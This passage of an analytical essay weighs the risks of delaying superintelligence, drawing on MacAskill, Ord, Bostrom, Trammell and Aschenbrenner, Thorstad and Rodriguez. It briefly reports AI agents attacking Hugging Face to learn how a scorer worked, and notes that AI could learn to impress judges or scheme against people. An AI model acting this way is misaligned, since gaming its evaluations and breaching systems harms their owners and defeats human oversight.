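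Hanson argues that the process has become much weaker. The small cultures have merged into a few very large ones, which are so rich and peaceful that they can survive bad habits for a long time. Values also change faster than they used to. Most random changes to a complicated machine make it work worse, and Hanson expects the same of rapid changes to a culture when there is little to correct them. His main example is the fall in birth rates, which are now below replacement level in more than half the world's countries. If this continues, he expects small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, to eventually replace today's dominant culture.

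If he is right, a longer wait gives values more time to get worse. But his theory is about which cultures last, and these need not be good ones. Slaveholding societies survived this kind of selection for thousands of years.

On some moral views, the two standards happen to agree about birth rates. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, generally think it is good to create more happy people. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the United States would have over a billion people today if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. A total utilitarian might call that fall an enormous loss, though many people would see it as a gain in women's freedom.

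### A narrow target

Even a society with much better values might miss most of the value it could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, argues that most of the value within our reach lies in a narrow range of possible futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well. They define value in terms of gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than the certainty of the lesser one.

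They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, a restored natural world and hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. But suppose people there owned digital beings as we now own software. No human would have any reason to complain, and the digital beings might not suffer, but the digital beings' lives could be far worse than they need to be. To use invented numbers, say each of the hundred billion people has a life worth 1, and each of a hundred trillion digital beings has a life worth 0.1 that could have been worth 1. That world would achieve only about 10% of its potential because of a single moral error.

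The opposite mistake, letting digital beings outvote everyone else, would be a disaster if human values have special importance. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

A toy model in the essay shows what happens if a future has to get several such things right. It scores a future on five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores. The average result is

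(½)⁵ ≈ 0.03

and half of all futures score less than 0.01. Even a future better than 99.9% of the others reaches only about 0.48.

These numbers are low because the model multiplies the five factors. If it averaged them instead, a typical future would score 0.5. The model also can't represent a future worse than extinction, because no factor falls below zero.

Many people would object to the coin toss too. Anyone who would rather have the common-sense utopia for certain than risk extinction for something better is in effect treating this utopia as already mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their own view isn't intuitively obvious, and that taking such a gamble could be wrong even if it had the better expected outcome. But they reply that it is surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral theory on which great futures are easy to reach. For example, if value grows in proportion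 to the resources people use well, a civilisation that stayed in our solar system would miss out on nearly all the value it could have achieved.

### Agreement

People often hit narrow targets when they aim at them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but thousands of aeroplanes exist because people set out to build them. *Convergence and Compromise* therefore asks whether people would aim for the best futures. The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone with power would come to hold an accurate moral view and want to act on it. In that case, even a dictator might produce a mostly great future, and a surprising number of people who read early drafts expected this.

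MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect a later society to converge on better values. If moral realism is true, they think the correct morality would probably strike most people as very strange. People could accept it without acting on it, as many do with arguments for giving more to charity, or avoid learning about it in case it changed what they wanted. If moral subjectivism is true, careful thinkers who start from different values have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions. Even two utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

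Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If groups no longer needed each other's approval, their values could move further apart.

Great wealth might make people more generous, because anyone who already has everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would increase the share of resources that people spend on altruism, but perhaps not to more than half. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, yet they give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that. Some selfish desires may also be unlimited, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival has.

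### Trade and threats

People with different values could still trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants to fill as much of space as possible with happy beings. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the small group, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. In other cases, people might share the same resources. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares only about wisdom could agree to create beings that have both.

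Trade works less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing for different uses, as when two religions each want every temple for their own god. It also fails if the people with the best values have nothing to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore worry that power could end up with a few people, which would leave fewer moral views represented, and that majorities could ban things that only a minority values.

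Threats could do even more damage. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or refuses and she carries out the threat. People with good values may be especially easy to exploit, because they care about more victims and are less willing to make threats themselves.

A simple calculation shows how much could depend on this. Let t be the share of resources that people spend on carrying out threats, and suppose that these resources do w times as much harm as the rest do good. The value of the future is then

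(1 − t) − wt

which falls to zero when t = 1/(1 + w). In draft work, MacAskill puts the weight of bads such as suffering at four to ten times that of goods such as happiness. If w is 10, spending about 9% of resources on threats would cancel out all the good in the world, and if w is 4, it would take 20%.

A later society might not need better values than ours to make better use of advanced AI. It could have much the same mixture of values but spread power more widely, make trade easier and prevent threats. But MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that such a system would last.

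MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After working through the arguments about agreement and trade, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity set aside time to work out its values. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from existential catastrophe and then reflecting on what kind of future to aim for, before doing anything irreversible. He guesses that this long reflection would be worth spending centuries or more on. MacAskill sees it as one possible form of viatopia. Neither wants a committee of philosophers to decide for everyone, and Ord expects science, art and ordinary life to continue throughout.

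Hanson thinks the plan would need an oppressive world government. He argued in 2021 that limited cooperation might be enough to prevent a few obvious disasters, but that small choices also add up to large, irreversible changes. When millions of families move to cities or have one child instead of four, nobody can undo the combined effect after a few generations. A government would have to control choices like these everywhere to keep humanity's options open for centuries. The people in charge might also never agree that the reflection had gone on long enough.

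Supporters can reply that the restrictions need only cover a few very large steps, such as claiming other star systems or fixing the values of all future AI systems. A government could watch for launches to other stars without interfering in family life. This answers the charge of oppression fairly well, but it leaves much of Hanson's point about small changes unanswered. By the time people finished reflecting, their culture could have drifted a long way from where it began.

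MacAskill accepts part of the objection. In *What We Owe the Future*, he describes a paradox in which a society has to make some institutions and ideas, such as free debate, permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent. He and Moorhouse also warn in *No Easy Eutopia* that a society too anxious about moral error could become overbearing and lose the freedom that progress needs.

A civilisation could reflect for five hundred years, reach excellent conclusions and still not act on them. According to Brown's history, many eighteenth-century Britons already believed that slavery was wrong but lacked a reason to act.

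### Could AI do the reflecting?

If AI could do this moral thinking for us, we would have much less need to wait for a wiser generation. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that such AI systems should eventually make most important decisions. The writer, a pseudonymous blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, thinks AI could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid change.

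The essay compares three kinds of future. In an "optimal world", AI finds the correct moral view and acts on it. In a "compromise world", there is no correct view, but AI works out an arrangement that does well by many reasonable values. For example, AI might act as a parliament would if each moral theory had seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. An "unguided world" carries on much as ours does. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of that. Both guesses assume something close to the narrow target described in *No Easy Eutopia*.

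People could instead keep control and ask AI for moral advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most people to ignore advice they dislike, or to choose an adviser who already agrees with them, as politicians do now. Bentham's Bulldog shares this doubt and takes it as a reason to let AI decide. But people who would reject an AI's advice have little reason to give it power over them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that rival groups might agree to let AI decide because each expects it to prove them right. They would have to agree before anyone knew what the AI would conclude. The essay also suggests that humans could keep control of the resources nearest to them.

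The proposal also has demanding conditions. Before handing over most decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming against them, that its preferences are coherent, that it will change its mind for good reasons, and that it has done well with less important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to test whether it is better at philosophy than the best humans. But ethics has no agreed set of answers, so philosophers might favour the AI that argued most persuasively for what they already believed. Training could make this worse. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how a scorer worked, and an AI rewarded for impressing human judges could learn to impress them rather than to reason well.

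The essay is mainly about whether to hand over decisions, and says little about when. Its conditions would take time to meet, and people can't fully test an AI's moral reasoning until they have built the AI. Someone who accepts the argument might therefore want to develop AI until it can reason well about ethics, and then pause while people test it, rather than wait for a wiser generation before going that far.

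The tests would be hardest to interpret if the AI reached a strange conclusion. Suppose it recommended filling distant galaxies with tiny minds in constant bliss. That might be correct if pleasure is all that matters, but a small fault in training could produce the same recommendation. People couldn't use their own moral sense to tell which had happened, since a Jamaican planter in 1750 would probably have thought an AI faulty if it had told him to free his slaves.

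## How likely is civilisation to destroy itself while it waits?

A society that wants to test its AI for ten years, or to think about its values for five hundred, has to survive that long. If people already have the means to destroy themselves, they may do so before they can use whatever wisdom they gain.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called this stage "technological adolescence". Amodei's 2026 essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a scientist says she would ask an alien civilisation how it got through this stage without destroying itself. Sagan also wrote of a "time of perils" that only some civilisations survive, by agreeing on limits. Some scientists suspected that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations always destroy themselves, but Sagan called such despair "quite premature" in a 1978 passage quoted by Nielsen (2023).

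Humanity has already come close to nuclear war. *The Precipice* (2020) describes an incident aboard a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships were dropping depth charges around it, the temperature inside was above 45°C, and the crew didn't know whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare their nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. The commander of the flotilla, Vasily Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused.

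Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) extends this worry to weapons not yet invented. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics might have allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from cheap household goods, but nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories.

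According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something terrible, nobody can make all states cooperate, and some of the world's billions of people would cause destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation, so the hypothesis also covers disasters from which civilisation might recover.

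Banning advanced AI would block one technology, but people would go on inventing others. We can't tell from the hypothesis how soon they might invent one that destroys civilisation, so a society deciding whether to wait also needs estimates of that risk.

### Ord's estimates without AI

Ord's table in *The Precipice* still has the best-known estimates of how likely each cause is to bring about an existential catastrophe in the hundred years from 2020. He put unaligned AI at 1 in 10 and all causes together at 1 in 6.

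| Cause other than AI | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33% |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopian regimes and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
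| Volcanoes, asteroids and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Sum | | about 9% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is slightly lower, about 8.7%. The yearly hazard h then satisfies

(1 − h)¹⁰⁰ = 0.913

which gives about 0.09% a year. People often round this to 0.1%.

The figures are Ord's best guesses after studying each risk. He said they show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the errors went the same way, the yearly hazard could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the forum writer MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. Ord also assumed that humanity would take these risks increasingly seriously. Without such a response, he would have put the total, including AI, at about 1 in 3.

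The first three rows make up 96% of the total, and they concern technologies that mostly don't exist yet or that nobody has thought of. Natural disasters are far better understood but add little to the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on how long humans and other mammals have survived, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The Precipice's *Errata* corrects the frequency of the largest volcanic eruptions from one every 80,000 years to one every 800,000, which barely changes the total.

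AI risk is also harder to separate from the other risks than the table suggests. MichaelA points out that Ord never states exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It may or may not include deliberate misuse of AI, or AI systems that upset the nuclear balance. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus, the disaster could belong in two rows of the table.

In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explained how his views had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were on a lower path than the worst forecasts and scientists had largely ruled out the most extreme warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the loss of a funder that had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace. For pandemics and AI, he saw some changes that raised the risk and others that lowered it. He gave no new numbers, because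 he had rounded the old ones so heavily that none of these changes was large enough to alter them.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events over shorter periods. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams and then revised their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results.

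| Human extinction by 2100 from | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts and superforecasters argued for months, but their estimates barely converged. Adding the last two rows and spreading the total over the 78 years to 2100 gives a hazard of about 0.02% a year for the experts and about 0.001% for the superforecasters. Ord's figures for the same two causes come to about 0.035% a year, less than twice the experts' figure. Most of the remaining difference between him and the experts comes from his rows for "unforeseen" and "other" risks. He also counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, whereas the tournament counted only extinction.

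It is unclear whether superforecasters or experts are more reliable. Superforecasters have done well on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a track record of forecasting a century ahead. Experts know the details better, though some probably chose to study a danger because it already worried them.

Later surveys by the same institute covered smaller disasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Such a war would almost certainly leave survivors, but that doesn't settle whether they could rebuild.

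Civilisation has survived the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, which rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly hazard. If the hazard had been 5% a year, the chance of surviving this long would have been under 2%. At 1% a year, ten times Ord's estimate, the chance would have been 44%, so a hazard that high is quite compatible with the record. The record may also make the hazard look lower than it was, since nobody would be here to study it if civilisation had destroyed itself.

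*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction by AI. Forecasts of extinction by engineered pandemics could be similarly unreliable, because there are no past cases to count. But any decision about waiting depends on some view of the danger, even if unstated.

### What ten or fifty years would cost

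The table below shows the chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly Ord's rate, a tenth of that rate, and ten times that rate.

| Yearly hazard | Over ten years | Over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |

At Ord's rate, a ten-year wait carries about a tenth of the risk that he attributed to unaligned AI. Whether waiting would make AI safer by enough to justify that risk depends on how fast safety research advances. Over much longer waits, even a small annual risk becomes serious. At a constant 0.1% a year, a long reflection of five hundred years would have a 39% chance of ending in catastrophe, which helps explain why Ord wants humanity to make itself safe before it begins one.

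The annual risk probably won't stay the same. Ord's figures are averages over a century, and his largest estimates are for technologies that are still developing. The risk from those causes may therefore be below 0.09% a year now and above it later. If so, waiting ten years would carry less risk in the 2030s than in the 2070s.

Weaker AI could make some of that danger arrive sooner. A society that stops short of superintelligence still has the AI systems it has already built, and it might keep improving them for some time. Ord warned in 2024 that language models could increase the number of people able to engineer pandemics.

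*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed biosecurity experts and biologists. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but later testing found that a model released in April 2025 already had. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. An epidemic on that scale would be far from an existential catastrophe. Still, the experts' estimates suggest that AI well short of superintelligence could make one of the hazards of waiting five times as likely, and that fairly ordinary precautions could undo most of the increase.

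The attack on Hugging Face, carried out by agents that were not superintelligent, similarly suggests that such systems can threaten computer security. A society that paused with them in wide use would face this danger throughout the pause, though it could also use them to find and repair weaknesses in its software.

The nuclear danger has grown as well. Ord predicted in 2024 that the number of warheads would most probably rise once New START expired, which it now has. A government that believed an enemy was about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI might attack while it still could, and an AI slowdown that neither side trusted might give it more time to consider doing so.

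### Could faster progress be safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology in general is usually a mistake for anyone who wants civilisation to last. In the simplest version of their model, each level of technology, A, carries a yearly hazard δ(A), and civilisation passes through every level in turn. The total risk X adds up the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

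X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). With faster progress (a larger dA/dt), civilisation spends less time at each level of A, so X falls.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year during the next hundred years of progress and zero after that. At the present pace, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the pace, the dangerous period lasts only fifty years and the chance is 4.9%. If technology stopped for good, the hazard would continue until a catastrophe happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that going back to the technology of 1924 would not be safe either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

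All this assumes that the danger eventually falls. A second version of the model tries to explain why it might. People can now give up some consumption to make themselves safer, and the hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where x is the share of possible consumption that they keep and δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard, because α is positive. But β is larger than α, so a society that puts all its gains from new technology into safety can reduce the hazard without becoming poorer.

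At first, people value extra consumption so highly that they give up none of it for safety, and the hazard rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution. Civilisation has a chance of lasting only if the value people place on extra consumption falls quickly enough as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think most economic evidence suggests that it does.

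In their simulation, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before it falls. This gives civilisation about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever, and leaping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose the 0.1% to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern, so the simulation isn't independent support for Ord's estimate.

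The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. In the earlier example, suppose doubling the pace also doubles the yearly hazard, because people carry out twice as many risky experiments each year. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.5% at either speed. If people also had less time to check each experiment and the hazard quadrupled, going faster would raise the chance to about 18%. The main danger from superintelligence is a step risk, so these two cases seem closer to it than the original example does.

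In a newer version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, treats the paper as a decisive case against a technological pause. That goes too far for a pause in AI alone, because the main result concerns progress in every field at once, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that it may be safer to speed up some technologies and hold back others.

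They also give an example in which safety improves only with time, however fast technology advances. Civilisation then has a chance if technology grows slowly, but fast growth makes a catastrophe certain. Anyone who thinks treaties, trustworthy institutions and experience take years to build, whatever machines can do, will find this example more realistic than the main model.

The model with safety spending also assumes that governments choose sensibly between safety and consumption. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one reader objects that governments, however rich, develop dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while they were getting richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the hazard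 from ever falling. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the first draft with contributions from Trammell himself, advised readers not to change their views much because of that draft.

### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad questions whether there is any good reason to expect the time of perils to end. Suppose that every century carries the same risk r of catastrophe, and that each century civilisation survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

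v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, this comes to 4v, or the value of four centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would add the value of only one more, because the risk would return in the next century.

On these assumptions, even a wiser civilisation that made excellent use of advanced AI would last only a few centuries on average, unless AI or something else made it much safer. If the risk fell to 1% a century, the same formula would give an average of 99 centuries. The high value that many people place on the long-run future therefore depends on the risk falling soon and by a lot.

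The Kuznets curve is one argument that the risk will fall as society gets richer. In the summary of his paper replying to it, Thorstad accepts that a richer society may care more about safety. But he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology rather than consumption, so cutting consumption would do little about them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their later model escapes this criticism, since it makes the hazard depend directly on technology and lets society restrict how people use it. The model still assumes that safety measures can outpace the danger. According to a comment in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online post that sets out Thorstad's argument, the first version makes a similar assumption, that safety research cuts risk exponentially and quickly. Nobody has shown, for example, that defences against engineered viruses will improve faster than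 the viruses.

In the post, Thorstad suggests that the arguments for a time of perils are too weak unless they appeal to AI. If he is right, and only AI could end the danger, a civilisation that delays advanced AI also delays its best chance of safety.

### How much of the danger would superintelligence remove?

If superintelligence would do nothing to prevent nuclear war, the risk of such a war is no reason to build it sooner, because the war would be just as likely either way. Only the danger that it would have removed counts against waiting. If it would remove a share q of the yearly hazard h, delaying it by T years costs roughly

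q × h × T

If risks other than superintelligence give civilisation a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, delaying superintelligence by fifty years adds nearly 5 percentage points to the chance of destruction, assuming superintelligence would end all those risks. If it would end only half of them, the delay adds about half as much.

Engineered pandemics are the risk that civilisation could reduce the most. Superintelligence could design vaccines and spot new diseases quickly, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and install equipment. Some of the best defences don't need superintelligence. Ord recommends sequencing the genetic material in waste water to catch outbreaks early, and cleaning indoor air with filters and germicidal light. After Covid, which may have killed more than 25 million people, he found British and American spending on future pandemics disappointingly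 weak. A society that waited could install these defences in the meantime, which would make waiting less dangerous. Superintelligence could also design pathogens, so its effect on the risk would depend heavily on who could use it and for what.

AI could lower the risk from nuclear weapons by helping rivals design and check a treaty, or raise it by helping one of them find the other's submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. Among Ord's "other" risks, superintelligence might help control nanotechnology, as Bostrom hoped, but it could also let a dictatorship last for ever.

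The "unforeseen" row, more than a third of the total, is the hardest to judge. Superintelligence might recognise a civilisation-destroying technology before anyone invented it. It would also speed up science, so people might make a century's worth of discoveries, dangerous ones included, in ten years.

Suppose, using invented figures, that superintelligence would remove three-quarters of the risk from engineered pandemics, half of the risk from nuclear war and environmental damage, and none of the rest. It would then remove about 30% of Ord's total, and a ten-year delay would add about 0.3 percentage points of risk rather than 1.

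The share could be far higher if a single authority used superintelligence to watch every laboratory and arsenal in the world. That would be one way to escape the vulnerability Bostrom describes in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", but it would concentrate power dangerously.

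## Would a civilisation rebuilt after a collapse do better?

Very few disasters could kill everyone. Even a virus designed to be as deadly as possible would have trouble reaching remote islands, Antarctic research stations and submarine crews, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors in New Zealand and parts of South America. If their descendants rebuilt an industrial society, they would eventually be able to build advanced AI. By then they might have learned from our mistakes, or they might be poorer, more hostile to one another and just as reckless.

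MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left about eight million alive.

### How long recovery might take

In a rough draft from 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how long recovery would take. She later published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects survivors to take it up again quickly wherever the climate allows. Industry is harder to judge because it began only once, in Britain. She guesses that if history ran again, people would take about 10,000 years on average to get from farming to industry, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

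Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, so Rodriguez multiplies several guesses about how much faster they would progress. Books might make recovery 1.1 to 2 times as fast, and healthier, faster-growing populations might make it 1.1 to 3 times as fast. Leftover machines and scarcer raw materials together might multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5. Her largest factor, 5 to 10, is for institutions and values that outlast the collapse. Together, these factors would make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic assumption about Britain.

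She calls her view of institutions "very speculative". Without that factor, the shorter range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years, and survivors might take longer than their ancestors did.

Rodriguez also puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%, but this estimate assumes that people would succeed in rebuilding if they had enough time. It accounts only for the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity first. She has since become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time.

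Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk that industrialisation may have been a "lucky shot". China and Bengal had most of the supposed ingredients but didn't industrialise. MichaelA replies in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (2020) that British industry may have spread too fast for anyone else to develop it independently. A commenter, David Manheim, adds that survivors would know that flying machines and instant communication were possible, which no earlier society knew. Manheim's reply seems stronger because it holds even if Britain industrialised by luck.

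### Fuel, minerals and know-how

Britain industrialised using coal that was easy to reach, and much of the world's easily reached coal has gone. According to MacAskill's summary, Dartnell's *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) concluded that industrialising again without such fuels would be difficult. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, an extract from the essay on the blog Isegoria, explains that making iron and other basic materials takes extreme heat, which usually means burning something. Charcoal is one candidate, but *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, leaves open whether it could replace coal.

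Rodriguez is more optimistic. Charcoal burns hotter than coal and is made from wood, which grows back. Some accessible coal also remains. In 2018, a single open-pit mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850. But the longer people mine before a collapse, the less coal will be left. Rodriguez thinks there might be enough natural resources to rebuild civilisation once or even a few times, but is much less sure that they would last if it collapsed many times.

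Minerals seem a smaller obstacle. People have used up most of the easily accessible sulphur, which is needed for fertiliser and much of the chemical industry, but survivors could extract it from pyrite, a common mineral, though the chemistry is more difficult. They would also have ruined cities full of refined metal. The first accurate metal screws took two or three centuries to perfect, but survivors could use a salvaged one to make more.

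Having an example to copy isn't always enough. Europeans lost the art of making concrete for well over a thousand years, even though Roman concrete buildings were still standing. They lacked the instructions, which survivors of a modern collapse would probably have. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would be unlikely to take part in a nuclear war.

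Scarcity could still be dangerous if it slowed the last part of the recovery. Suppose a rebuilt society had weapons that gave it a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year. If it needed 100 years to reach lasting safety, it would have a 9.5% chance of destroying itself first. If expensive fuel and metals extended this to 300 years, the chance would be about 26%.

### Going through it twice

A collapse could also come after people had built superintelligence and survived. If the collapse destroyed the AI systems and the knowledge behind them, later generations would have to develop advanced AI and solve the alignment problem again. MacAskill calls this added danger "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill again and again.

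His model starts with p, the chance of existential catastrophe during civilisation's first run through the time of perils. Civilisation gets through with probability 1 − p. It then has a chance q of suffering a catastrophic setback, after which it recovers and faces the risk p again. The total risk is

p + (1 − p) × q × p

MacAskill sets p at about 17%, based on Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century, and supposes that q is 10%. The chance of surviving the first run and then suffering a setback is 0.83 × 0.10, or 8.3%. Multiplying that by 17% gives an extra risk of about 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 18.4%.

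The second run could end in another setback, and so could the third. If E is the total risk for a civilisation at the start of any run, then E = p + (1 − p)q × E, because a setback puts it back where it began. Solving for E gives

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q)

With the same figures, E is about 18.5%, so allowing for endless repetition adds almost nothing. If q were 50%, E would be 29%, and civilisation would go through the time of perils 1.7 times on average.

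The effect on particular dangers can be much larger. Ord gave nuclear war a 0.1% chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe. If there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of superintelligence causes a setback, and the second run then has a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, this adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk from nuclear war. That makes nuclear war six times as important as its direct risk alone would.

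MacAskill thinks the many people who would expect an aligned superintelligence to prevent such wars overestimate how quickly people would put a trusted system in charge of the world's safety. Several rival states might control superintelligence, and AI could make engineered pandemics easier before anyone had built adequate defences. On the other hand, robots can't catch a virus, so a society that had them might keep its power stations and factories running through even a terrible pandemic. In that case, 10% could be too high for q.

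### A safer or a more dangerous second run

There is little reason to expect the second run to be exactly as dangerous as the first. If its risk is p₂, the total becomes

p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

To use invented figures, p₂ might be only 8% if the survivors inherit printed instructions for aligning AI and are determined not to rush, but 35% if they have lost the instructions and live in hostile states that distrust one another.

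| Risk in the second run | Added by the possibility of a setback | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.7 points | 17.7% |
| 17%, as in the first run | 1.4 points | 18.4% |
| 35% | 2.9 points | 19.9% |

Even if the second AI transition were perfectly safe, the total risk would still be 17%, so a civilisation that has already survived the transition gains no safety by repeating it.

Which row is closest to the truth depends partly on why the first run succeeded. The next civilisation is more likely to repeat a success that came from the problem being easy than one that came from luck. If alignment turns out to be easy, it should be easy for the next civilisation too, whereas avoiding an engineered pandemic may depend more on luck. When a reader raised this objection with MacAskill, he agreed that it reduces the extra risk from AI.

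MacAskill nevertheless expects a second run to be more dangerous, because he thinks our society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If he is right, a society chosen at random would probably do worse. If the risk from AI is 5% now and would be 20% in a second run, a 10% chance of a setback adds nearly 2 percentage points, about 40% of the original risk. But we have only one history, so nobody knows how well an average society would do.

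### What would be left of AI safety research

Most research on AI safety exists only as computer files. Solid-state drives can begin to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. GitHub has stored copies of software in the Arctic on film meant to last 500 to 1,000 years, though survivors would need equipment to read it. Even if an old AI system's files were intact, survivors would need working chips and compatible software to run it.

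Much of what AI researchers know isn't written down. They have learned from experience which training methods fail and what a strange result usually means. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave many who could farm, but perhaps only a few dozen who had ever tried to align an AI system.

If some computers still worked, people could keep copying the most important files from one to another. The central ideas might also fit into a short book. Some methods for controlling today's AI, such as training by reward, are close to the methods that make it capable, so a society that rediscovered one might well rediscover the other. In the worst case, the survivors would keep the instructions for building powerful AI but lose the ones for making it safe.

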